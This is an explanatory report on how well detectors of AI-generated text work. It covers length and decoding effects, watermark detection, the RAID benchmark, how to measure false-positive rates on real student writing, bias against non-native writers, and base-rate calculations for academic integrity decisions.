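Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, measured how text length and decoding strategy affect trained classifiers. They had a version of GPT-2 write 250,000 excerpts with each of three decoding strategies: pure sampling, top-k with k = 40, and top-p with p = 0.96. They combined each set with 250,000 human-written web excerpts and cut the texts to ten lengths from 2 to 192 tokens. Then they fine-tuned a separate BERT classifier for each combination of strategy and length.

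With pure sampling and top-p, accuracy rose from 55% on the shortest excerpts to about 81% on the longest. With top-k, it was already above 80% at 16 tokens. The top-k result is partly an artefact, because GPT-2 wrote without a prompt and so always picked the first token from the same 40. Two tokens were enough for about 90% accuracy, but this dropped to about 65% when every AI excerpt began with one token of human text.

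Ippolito and colleagues trained each classifier on texts of the same length as those it was tested on. A detector trained mainly on whole articles may do worse on short passages than their classifiers did.

In Jabarian and Imas's 2025 comparison of commercial detectors, the shorter kinds of writing were usually harder. The ranges cover the four generators:

| Kind of writing | Average words, human texts | GPTZero AUROC | Originality.ai AUROC | Pangram AUROC |
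|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0.982–0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Résumés | 790 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| News | 460 | 0.987–0.995 | 0.999–1.000 | 1.000 |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.963–0.985 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |

Length cannot explain all the differences, since GPTZero did better on résumés than on the longer novel excerpts. The GPTZero figures use averaged sentence scores, which the company objects to. Jabarian and Imas consider only Pangram usable on passages of under 50 words.

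### When longer texts do not help

DetectGPT is an exception to the usual pattern. Mitchell and colleagues sorted their test passages into three equal groups by length and calculated the AUROC for each. It rose with length for some combinations of dataset and generator and fell for others.

Mitchell and colleagues think this may happen because T5, the model that rewrites parts of each passage, fails to fill the gaps correctly when there are more than about 20 at once. DetectGPT hides 15% of the words, two per gap, so a passage of about 270 words has 20 gaps and an 800-word essay has 60. They suggest filling the gaps in several smaller rounds, but they did not test this.

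Extra text also doesn't help if it exceeds the detector's input limit. RoBERTa's limit is 512 tokens, or about 360 English words, and a classifier based on it ignores anything beyond that unless the tester splits the text and combines the scores.

Human text can hide an AI-written passage in the same document. Suppose a 1,000-token document contains 100 tokens from a watermarked model, 80 of them green, and 900 human-written tokens, half of them green. The whole document has 530 green tokens and a z-score of 1.9, although the AI passage alone would score 6.0. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) tested a detector that searches for the continuous passage with the highest z-score, and it did much better on such mixtures. However, searching many passages gives a human-written document more chances of a high score, so the detector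 needs a stricter threshold.

The same study measured how much text a detector needs after heavy rewriting. Fourteen graduate students rewrote watermarked answers to try to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length, and the best could win a $100 gift certificate. The detector needed about 800 tokens (560 words) on average to find the watermark at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, so some rewritten texts would need to be longer. In the study's usual setting, where a quarter of the vocabulary is green, this corresponds to about 32% green tokens, compared with 25% by chance.

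GPT-3.5 rewrote the text less thoroughly but often shortened it, sometimes by more than half. On text rewritten by GPT-3.5 or Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, the watermark detector had an AUROC above 0.85 with about 200 tokens and above 0.9 with 600.

### Why top-k and top-p make AI text easier to detect

Top-k and top-p sampling remove the least likely tokens before the model picks one. People keep using such words, so the difference between human and AI text grows. The table shows the average log probability per word for the "She opened the" example:

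| How the words are chosen | Average log probability |
|---|---|
| Novelist using all four words equally | −1.57 |
| Pure sampling | −1.21 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 (*window* removed) | −1.09 |
| Top-k, k = 2 (*box* and *window* removed) | −0.92 |
| Greedy decoding (always *door*) | −0.69 |

Text sampled with top-p would be detectable even if the model's probabilities matched human writing perfectly. Suppose the tokens that top-p excludes have a combined probability of 4% at every position. A 50-token human text would have a 13% chance of containing none of them, and a 200-token text only a 0.03% chance. A detector with access to the model's probabilities could therefore recognise nearly every 200-token human text, because it would contain at least one excluded token. In practice, the generator and its prompt are rarely known, so detectors usually cannot apply this test directly.

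Mitchell and colleagues measured the effect on zero-shot detectors, with each of five generators scoring its own text. The table gives average AUROCs:

| Detector and texts | Pure sampling | Top-k, k = 40 | Top-p, p = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log probability, news (XSum) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Mean log probability, Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Mean log probability, stories | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
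| DetectGPT, news (XSum) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DetectGPT, Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| DetectGPT, stories | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the rise from 0.83 to 0.92 on news would more than double the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. The decoding strategy also affects comparisons between detectors. On news, DetectGPT's lead over mean log probability was 0.14 with pure sampling but only 0.06 with top-p.

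For trained classifiers, the decoding strategy of the training texts matters too. Ippolito and colleagues tested classifiers trained on one strategy on text from the others, using excerpts of 192 tokens. Guessing would score about 50%:

| Training texts | Accuracy on top-k | Accuracy on top-p | Accuracy on pure sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90% | 57% | 44% |
| Top-p | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Pure sampling | 48% | 64% | 82% |
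| Equal mix of all three | 89% | 74% | 72% |

The classifier trained on top-k text probably learned to associate rare words with human writing, and pure sampling produces many rare words. A poor threshold may also explain some of its failures on pure-sampling text, because its average AI probability was only 14.5% on a set that was half AI text from pure sampling.

University students who had gone through ten examples as a group were least accurate on top-k text, which was the easiest for the classifiers to detect. Top-k sampling avoids the odd word choices that human readers notice, but it makes the text statistically more uniform.

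### RAID: four decoding settings and 12 detectors

RAID is the largest test of decoding strategies among these studies. Dugan and colleagues collected 14,971 human texts of eight kinds: scientific abstracts, book summaries, news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia introductions. They gave 11 models the title of each text and asked for a new text of the same kind. The models included GPT-2, ChatGPT, GPT-4, and both the base and chat versions of Mistral and MPT.

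Every model generated text with greedy decoding and with pure sampling at a temperature of 1. Six open models were also run with each method plus a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. This produced 509,014 AI texts. Eleven kinds of changes meant to evade detectors, such as swapping in synonyms, brought the collection to more than 6 million texts.

The repetition penalty divides a token's raw score by 1.2 if the token has already been used. Suppose *door* has already appeared and has a raw score of 5. The penalty lowers its score to 4.17 and its probability from 50% to 30%. The probability of *letter* rises from 25% to 35%, so even greedy decoding now picks *letter*. The penalty also applies to common words such as "the", so it pushes the model towards words it would otherwise rarely use.

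Dugan and colleagues report each detector's "accuracy", by which they mean the share of AI texts it caught at a 5% false-positive rate. On unaltered texts, Originality.ai caught 85% on average, Binoculars 80%, Fast-DetectGPT 74% and GPTZero 67%. ZeroGPT's false-positive rate could not go below 16.9%, so its 66% is not comparable with the others.

Detectors did substantially better on greedy decoding than on pure sampling, with or without the penalty. Adding the repetition penalty reduced the share caught by up to 38 percentage points. The best and worst results on news show how much generator and settings can change a result together:

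| Detector | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | ChatGPT, sampling: 100% | MPT, greedy with penalty: 14% |
| RADAR | GPT-2, greedy: 100% | Mistral, sampling with penalty: 40% |
| Binoculars | GPT-4, greedy: 100% | Mistral, sampling with penalty: 0.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | GPT-4, greedy: 100% | MPT, sampling with penalty: 0% |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | GPT-2, greedy: 100% | GPT-4, sampling: 7% |

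Every row compares two generators, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of decoding. The last row involves no repetition penalty, and the classifier probably failed there because it was trained only on GPT-2 text.

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT may have scored near zero because MPT's texts were less predictable than the human texts. Both methods look for text that is more predictable than expected under a language model. Measured with GPT-2, average perplexity was 67 for MPT's texts and 21 for the human texts. The MPT average includes texts written with and without the penalty.

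Comparing RAID's averages for different generators also requires care, because half the texts by the six open models were generated with the repetition penalty, while none by ChatGPT or GPT-4 were. Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts and 62% of base Mistral's, but some of this gap may come from the penalty. Comparing Mistral's base and chat versions is fairer because both used the same four settings. Binoculars caught 92% of the chat version's texts, 30 percentage points more than for the base version.

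The loss of up to 38 points does not apply directly to current chatbots. Dugan and colleagues did not test OpenAI's version of the penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from a used token's score instead of dividing it.

### How decoding strengthens or weakens a watermark

A watermark depends on a choice between plausible words, so it is weakest where entropy is low. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, an average of 86% of the words after "She opened the" would be green. This would fall to 56% if *door* had a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. At these rates, the average z-score would reach 4 after about 31 tokens in the first example and nearly 1,000 in the second.

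Kirchenbauer and colleagues' first watermark test shows the same pattern. At a threshold of z = 4, the detector identified all 375 texts with the highest entropy, so all its misses were in the lowest-entropy quarter.

Low temperatures make a model's choices more predictable, which helps detectors based on log probability but gives SynthID-Text less variety in the tokens it chooses from. With greedy decoding, every candidate in its tournament would be the same token, so the text would carry no watermark. A test at a temperature of 1 therefore does not show how well SynthID-Text works at 0.2.

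Beam search can make the green-list watermark easier to detect. The program raises the scores of green tokens before the search compares whole continuations, so the search favours continuations with many green tokens. When the search kept four continuations at a time, the detector caught 99.6% of the texts at z = 4, compared with 98.4% for ordinary sampling, a difference of only about six texts out of 500.

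The gain was clearer with a weaker watermark. At δ = 1, the share of watermarked texts detected at z = 4 rose from 77% with ordinary sampling to 87% with an eight-way beam search. At z = 5, it rose from 50% to 81%.

### Checks for any reported figure

- Look for results by text length. A detector that catches 98% of 1,000-word essays and 42% of 50-word answers catches 70% of an equal mix, which describes neither group.
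- Convert lengths to the same unit. Ippolito and colleagues' longest excerpts had 192 tokens, which is only about 135 words.
- Compare the lengths of the human and AI texts. In RAID, the human texts averaged 378 tokens and those by GPT-3 only 186. A classifier trained on such a set could learn to use length itself as a sign of AI.
- Find out how much of a long text the detector reads and how it combines the scores of separate parts.
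- Check the temperature, top-k, top-p and any repetition penalty, both for the test texts and for a classifier's training texts. If the report gives only the generator's name, the result may not hold at other settings.
- Check whether a comparison changes only one condition. If one detector was tested on greedy text and another on sampled text, their rates do not show which is better.
- Compare the test's settings with those that writers really get. Some current APIs fix the temperature, and most people use a chatbot's app or website without choosing any decoding settings. Jabarian and Imas's temperature of 0.7, for example, may differ from what a student's chatbot uses. The safest test texts come from the same service, with its normal settings and realistic prompts.

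## Measuring the false-positive rate on the writers who will be judged

A false-positive rate applies only to one detector, one threshold and one group of writers. Pangram falsely flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts, but a college can't infer from that how often it will falsely flag first-year students' essays. The college can measure this rate itself, without any fully AI-generated essays. It needs a written rule on AI use, texts of known origin, a fixed threshold, a separate set of test texts and a margin of error.

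### Decide what counts as AI-written

The same flag can be a mistake under one rule and correct under another:

| How the text came about | No AI allowed | AI may polish the wording | AI may suggest ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it alone | false positive | false positive | false positive |
| A person wrote it, AI polished it | correct | false positive | correct |
| AI supplied the ideas, a person wrote it | correct | correct | false positive |
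| AI supplied the ideas and wrote it | correct | correct | correct |

Peer review has real examples of the first two rules. The machine learning conference ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025, while ICLR's rules for 2026 let them polish reviews they had written themselves. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested detectors on both kinds of text. They took human reviews from 2013 to 2017, had language models polish them, and had the same models write new reviews of the same papers:

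| Share labelled "AI" | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Human reviews polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Reviews written entirely by AI | 98.3% | 95.8% | 70% |

The middle row is a false-positive rate under ICLR's rule but a very low true-positive rate under ICML's. A conference that allows polishing also needs to know what share of honest reviewers polish their reviews to calculate a detector's overall false-positive rate. If 60% do, GPTZero's overall rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 3.4% = 2.4%.

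A tester has to polish the test texts the way the writers do, because the polishing prompt also affects how often detectors label a text "AI". Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content and discarded any polished review more than 1.25 times as long as the original. When they left out that instruction or uploaded the paper along with the review, the models sometimes added new points, and the detectors labelled the results "AI" significantly more often. Edits in the style of the grammar checker Grammarly did not cause this problem.

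A tester must also decide which verdicts count as a flag. The 3.1% and 3.4% above exclude texts labelled "mixed", a verdict that Pangram and GPTZero also give. Other studies of polished text report far higher rates. In their study of letters to a dermatology journal, summarised in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) found that detectors flagged 75% to 85% of the letters after AI had polished them for readability. According to Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, only 15% to 25% of the polished letters were flagged with high confidence. Different detectors and prompts may explain part of the gap between studies, and so may the choice of which verdicts to count.

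*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* shows how the measured false-positive rate depends on the definition of AI-written text. In the study, 99 people wrote 362 short texts in an editor that logged every keystroke and every request to a language model, so the origin of each word is known. One definition counts a sentence as AI-written if at least half of its tokens came from the model. Another does the same but counts sentences that the model only polished as human-written. Switching from the first definition to the second raises GPTZero's false-positive rate from 18% to 54% and Pangram's from 34% to 60%, even though the sentences and the detectors' verdicts are the same.

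For whole documents, the same study reports false-positive rates of 11.5% for GPTZero and 15.5% for Pangram, compared with near-zero rates in other tests. It counts a document as human-written if less than half of it came from AI, and it counts a verdict of "mixed" as a flag. Its baseline scores imply that about 148 documents were human-written by this definition, but only 95 contained no AI text. Many of the "false positives" may therefore be documents that really were mixed. Neither rate measures how often the detectors flag someone who never used AI.

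*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) scores lightly edited text in two ways, as AI text and as assisted human writing, and warns against comparing the resulting rates as ordinary errors. The clearest solution is to report separate rates for texts untouched by AI and for each permitted use of AI, so that readers can apply whichever rule is in force.

### Collect human texts of known origin

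Essays from recent years are the least safe test material, though the most obvious, because they may contain AI text. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a survey in which 94% of UK undergraduates said they used generative AI for assessed work, and 12% put AI text straight into their submissions. If 12% of the essays in a supposedly human sample contained such text, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 12%.

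Discarding the recent essays that a detector flags makes matters worse, because it also discards the false positives that the tester wants to count.

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that Plagramme, a commercial detector, flagged 4 of 100 Czech thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021 and 11 of 100 from 2023 to 2025. The increase may reflect real AI use, as the paper suggests, but nobody knows which of the newer abstracts were written with AI, and with 100 texts in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

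Texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 avoid most of this uncertainty, but a vendor may have trained its detector on them if they are public. Saha and colleagues warn that the low false-positive rates they found on human-written reviews may be optimistic for this reason. A college's archive of old, unpublished essays is better because a vendor is less likely to have trained on it, but it can't represent new assignments or students who have since picked up phrases from chatbots.

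The alternative is to watch people write. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, every participant wrote one text with the language model switched off. The researchers discarded any text into which someone had pasted more than 60 characters from elsewhere, a strict rule that also removed some texts written without AI. Supervised writing is slow and expensive, and an essay written in half an hour under supervision may differ from one written at home over a week. A college could use archived essays for most of its sample and a smaller supervised set to check whether current students get similar scores.

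The texts must also match the genre and length of those the detector will judge. Al Ali and colleagues trained a classifier on Czech books, newspapers and magazines, along with imitations by GPT-4o. At the same threshold, its false-positive rate varied enormously:

| Human texts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Other texts from the training collection | 0.3% |
| Wikipedia articles | 15% |
| Online news | 28% |
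| Thesis abstracts from 2020–2021 | 66% |

Someone who tested only on the first row would call this detector excellent. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, found the same weakness in classifiers that use measurable features of style, such as vocabulary and sentence structure. The classifiers did well on the benchmark they were trained on and much worse on others, and the most important features differed between benchmarks.

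Invisible formatting can change the result. Al Ali and colleagues' classifier flagged 28% of essays by native Czech schoolchildren when the essays contained non-breaking spaces, which keep two words on the same line. After the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, it flagged 58%. Test essays should therefore go through the same file conversion as real submissions.

### Set the threshold, then test on other texts

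A detector's default threshold may not suit any group of writers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that researchers and university applicants had sent to an editing company. They converted each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged every manuscript that scored above 0.5. On the 104,752 manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for average log-rank.

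A detector that flags every human text has its threshold in the wrong place, but its scores may still be useful. Log-rank, for example, had an AUROC of 0.78 in Tufts and colleagues' tests. Binoculars' threshold may have been so strict that it would have missed most AI text. Park and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no AI texts.

A tester can use a calibration set to choose a threshold that gives the false-positive rate they want. For example, the tester could score 999 human essays and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new human essay from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top ten, and therefore above the threshold, is 10/1,000, or 1%.

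That 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. For 95% of those sets, the true rate at the resulting threshold is between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With only 99 essays and the threshold set at the highest score, the average is still 1%, but the true rate could easily be above 3%.

Retesting the detector on the calibration essays can't show which of these rates applies. With any detector, exactly nine of the 999 essays score above the tenth-highest score, so the result would always be 0.9%. Saha and colleagues set the thresholds for their open detectors strictly enough that no review in the calibration set crossed them, but Fast-DetectGPT still flagged 0.2% of other human reviews. The test therefore needs new essays, preferably by different students, since one student's essays tend to resemble each other.

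Commercial detectors often apply a built-in threshold, in which case the tester can skip calibration and use all the essays for the test. With or without calibration, the tester must fix the threshold, the detector's version, the minimum length and the treatment of "mixed" verdicts before testing begins. A tester who changes any of these after seeing the results needs another set of essays.

The test must also cover every step of the decision. Pangram divides long documents into sections called windows. The reviews in Saha and colleagues' study averaged about 350 words and mostly fitted into one window, so the 3.1% false-positive rate is a rate per window. Suppose a human-written paper has ten windows, each with a 3% chance of a false flag. If the windows are independent, a rule that rejects a paper for any flagged window would have a 26% chance of rejecting this one, which would be reckless.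 A rule that requires at least five flagged windows would look very safe, because the chance of rejection would be about 5 in a million.

But windows by the same author may not be independent, because a style that triggers the detector in one place may do so throughout. Only a test on whole papers can show whether it does. The same applies to a school that combines several detectors, as Nakajima and Mizuno's result of 11.9% for 23 detectors showed.

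### State how uncertain the rate is

A test with no false positives does not prove a rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. (The limit of 0.74% for none in 500, from *TANGO*, follows 3.7/n instead, because it belongs to a two-sided interval that allows an error of only 2.5% in each direction.)

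In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero before using one of them to look for AI-written pages among the sources that AI search engines cite. They report no false positives on 200 human texts from the RAID benchmark, and describe this as roughly in line with the vendors' figure of about 1 in 10,000. The result is compatible with that figure, but also with a rate of 1.5%, which is 150 times as high.

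Results from small tests can also be consistent even when they look different. A study cited by Do found that a detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, reports a false-positive rate below 1% for whole documents, according to Pudasaini and colleagues. (It reports a rate below 4% for single sentences, so the unit matters here too.) A detector with a true rate of exactly 1% would flag none of 160 assignments about one time in five.

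The calculation is similar when a test finds some false positives. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test of Pangram, the 95% interval ran from 0.0005% to 0.11%. At a true rate of 0.11%, a sample of 5,000 texts would produce one false positive or none only 2.5% of the time, and at 0.0005% it would produce one or more only 2.5% of the time. The interval includes the vendors' figure of 1 in 10,000, but also rates 20 times lower and 11 times higher, so even 5,000 texts are too few to confirm that figure.

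The table shows how many texts a tester needs to claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than a given limit:

| False positives found | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% | Limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

Supporting a claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 human texts with no false positives. A detector whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time, because it would average three errors on that many texts. A detector with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass 74% of the time.

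Few schools have 30,000 suitable essays, and most don't need them. A college that will accept a rate of 1% can support that limit with 300 essays if the detector flags none of them. If the detector flags one, the college needs 175 more, all without a flag. It should decide on this extension before it starts, because a tester who keeps adding essays until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck. (Planning for a second look also raises the chance of a wrong conclusion slightly, so a cautious tester would collect 475 from the start.)

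These numbers hold only if the texts are independent. If 200 students contribute five essays each, and the detector tends to flag either all of a student's essays or none, the 1,000 essays provide little more information than 200 independent ones would. If the test finds no false positives, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is then closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. Taking one essay per student avoids this problem. Confidence intervals also don't account for mistakes in the earlier steps, such as testing on the wrong genre or on essays that AI helped to write.

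### The 91 TOEFL essays

A detector's overall false-positive rate can be much lower than its rate for some writers. If it wrongly flags 5 of 900 essays by native speakers and 5 of 100 by other students, the overall rate is 1%, but the rate for the second group is 5%.

The best-known evidence that false-positive rates can differ between groups of writers comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025), adds that all seven detectors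 flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and that 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict the text. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words and simpler phrases, so their writing is more predictable, and detectors that treat predictability as a sign of AI flag it. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

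An experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays, even though AI had now edited them. When ChatGPT simplified the word choices in the American essays, the detectors flagged more. ChatGPT may have changed more than vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't prove that word choice alone was responsible.

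The gap is too large to be due to chance, since a rate of 61% among 91 essays has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. But all the TOEFL essays came from one Chinese educational forum, so they can't represent people with other first languages or other levels of English. The comparison group was younger pupils writing on different tasks, so age, topic and exam conditions may explain part of the difference. The 61.3% is also an average over seven detectors from early 2023, so it isn't an estimate for any detector on sale today.

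### What later tests found

Vendors have published rebuttals, as Do notes. Their retests on these 91 essays deserve little weight, because researchers and companies have had access to the essays for years and a vendor could have trained its detector on them.

Al Ali and colleagues, who work at universities, ran Plagramme on the same two sets of essays, using access provided by the vendor. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%, 95% interval 16% to 33%) and none of the American ones. This rate is far below 61.3%, and also below the 48% of the best detector in the original study, but it would still be unacceptable for any school. Perplexity doesn't explain the remaining gap between the two sets, because it had almost no correlation with Plagramme's scores for these essays.

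Al Ali and colleagues found no consistent gap in Czech. Plagramme flagged 2 of 100 essays by non-native speakers and 1 of 100 by native schoolchildren, though samples of this size could miss a difference of several percentage points. Non-native essays were also less predictable than native ones, the opposite of the English result. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that a small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but grammar and spelling mistakes make it less so. Czech has many more word endings than English, which leaves more room for mistakes.

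This helps to make sense of Park and colleagues' results on professional editing. Their 135,389 pairs of texts each consist of a non-native writer's manuscript and the version a native-speaking editor corrected, so author and topic stay the same. The table gives false-positive rates for manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, at the uncalibrated threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
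|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Lastde++ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE (trained classifier) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR (trained classifier) | 88.3% | 86.4% |

Editing raised the false-positive rates of two detectors that use word probabilities, perhaps because correcting mistakes makes a text more predictable, but lowered those of two trained classifiers. This suggests that non-native style isn't the whole problem, because then editing should have lowered every rate. Depending on the detector, a writer who pays for editing to avoid suspicion may be more likely to be flagged.

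Another table in the study shows these changes going in the same directions, but their sizes differ somewhat. The study includes no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether non-native writers have a higher false-positive rate. The study also tested no commercial detectors, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the data.

The wider literature is just as mixed. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) reports on a 90-study review published in *Discover Education* on October 17, 2026. The review found problems with language differences and false positives, and large variation between detectors. The MercoPress article gives no rates and links to the website of a company that sells a detector. An average over the 90 studies would also mix old detectors with new ones. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection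 of L2 Academic Writing* (2026), a small case study, starts from the premise that academic prose in a second language is predictable. The Czech results show that this can't be taken for granted in every language.

These studies give good reason to check for a gap, but none provides a figure that a school can apply to its own students. The English results suggest that the gap has shrunk since 2023, at least for one detector, but they don't show that it has disappeared.

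### Compare groups within the same test

A school can avoid the main weakness of the TOEFL comparison by comparing students of the same age on the same assignments. It should choose the groups in advance, because 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level would be expected to produce one significant gap by chance alone.

The groups also need sensible definitions. Shue and colleagues compared letters by authors in three Asian countries with letters by authors in the United States. Du and Koga object that many researchers at American institutions grew up speaking another language, so an author's address is a poor substitute for language background. Asking students about their language background, with their consent, is more accurate. First language alone may not be enough. The Czech study suggests that proficiency also matters, since essays by more advanced learners were more predictable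 than those by less advanced ones.

A tester needs about 770 essays from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 1% and 3%. A college with only 60 non-native English speakers might test one essay from each and find no false positives, but the upper confidence limit on their false-positive rate would still be 4.9%. The college should report this limit instead of writing that it found no bias.

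False-positive rates can also differ between native and non-native speakers when a detector treats their prose alike. Suppose a college allows AI polishing, and its detector flags no untouched essays but 3.1% of polished ones, as Pangram did with peer reviews. If 80% of non-native speakers and 20% of native speakers polish their essays, their false-positive rates are 2.5% and 0.6%. Shue and colleagues found that detectors flagged most polished letters regardless of the writer's language background, which fits this pattern. Reporting false-positive rates by both group and permitted AI use would show where such a gap comes from.

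If one group's false-positive rate is too high, the college can raise the threshold for everyone until that group's rate is acceptable, then confirm the result on new essays. The detector will then miss more AI text. Using a separate threshold for each group would miss less, but the college would have to record every student's language background and hold students to different standards. If a commercial detector has a fixed threshold, the college may only be able to decide whether to use it.

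## From a flagged text to an accusation: base rates and consequences

A college needs more than its detector's false-positive rate to know how likely it is that AI wrote a flagged essay, because that likelihood also depends on how many of the essays AI wrote. At a 1% false-positive rate, far more than 1% of the flags can be wrong.

### How many flags are correct

Suppose AI wrote a share π of N essays. The detector correctly flags N × π × TPR essays and wrongly flags N × (1 − π) × FPR. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged essays that AI really wrote, is therefore:

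PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Take 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 10%, and a detector that catches 90% of AI essays. It flags 900 of the 1,000 AI essays. At a 1% FPR, it also flags 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 900 of 990 flags (91%) are correct. At a 5% FPR, there are 450 false flags and only 67% of all flags are correct. The table adds some other cases:

| Base rate | FPR | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are correct |
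|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 10% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 180 | 10 | 95% |
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 2% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on the base rate, so the same detector can be reliable on one set of essays and unreliable on another. In a supervised exam, the base rate might be 0.1%, or 10 AI essays in 10,000. A detector that catches 90% of AI essays at a 1% FPR would then flag 9 AI essays and about 100 human ones, and only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

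The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that AI wrote a flagged essay are the odds before the flag multiplied by TPR/FPR, which is 90 for the detector with a 1% FPR. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so a flag raises them to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. Other evidence can change the starting odds, so a teacher who watched a student draft the essay in class should start from much lower odds than the course average.

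Few schools know their base rate, π, but they can calculate the largest share of flags that could be false from the detector's FPR and the share of essays it flags. False flags make up (1 − π) × FPR of all essays, which is never more than the FPR. The share of flags that are false is therefore at most the FPR divided by the share of essays flagged. Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) reports that Turnitin had flagged 10.3% of more than 65 million student papers as at least 20% AI-written. If its FPR at that cutoff was 1%, at most 9.7% of those flags were false. If it was 4%, up to 39% were.

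### How the risk adds up for one student

A student may hand in 40 essays during a degree. If each honest essay has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, an honest student has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of at least one false flag. At an FPR of 0.02%, that chance is 0.8%.

The errors are probably not independent, because one person's essays share a style. Suppose that for a tenth of honest students, the detector has a 10% chance of flagging each essay, and that it never flags the other students. The overall FPR is still 1%, but now only about 10% of honest students ever receive a false flag. Students in the affected tenth are almost certain to be flagged at least once, and they average four false flags each.

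This matters when a school treats repeated flags as confirmation. If errors are independent, the chance that the detector flags both of two given essays by an honest student is 1 in 10,000. In the second example, it is 1 in 1,000 overall and 1 in 100 for the students whose style the detector flags more often. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on the web. One detector's false positives were concentrated on particular sites, and they think the sites' templates triggered it.

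### What two universities calculated

Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, four months after its launch. The university's *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023) calculates that the 1% false-positive rate Turnitin claimed at launch would have meant around 750 papers wrongly labelled as partly AI-written, out of the 75,000 the university submitted in 2022. The university also objected that Turnitin did not explain how the tool worked, and cited evidence of bias against non-native English writers.

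Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) reports that Turnitin analysed 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024 and estimates that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 1,485 of them were wrongly flagged.

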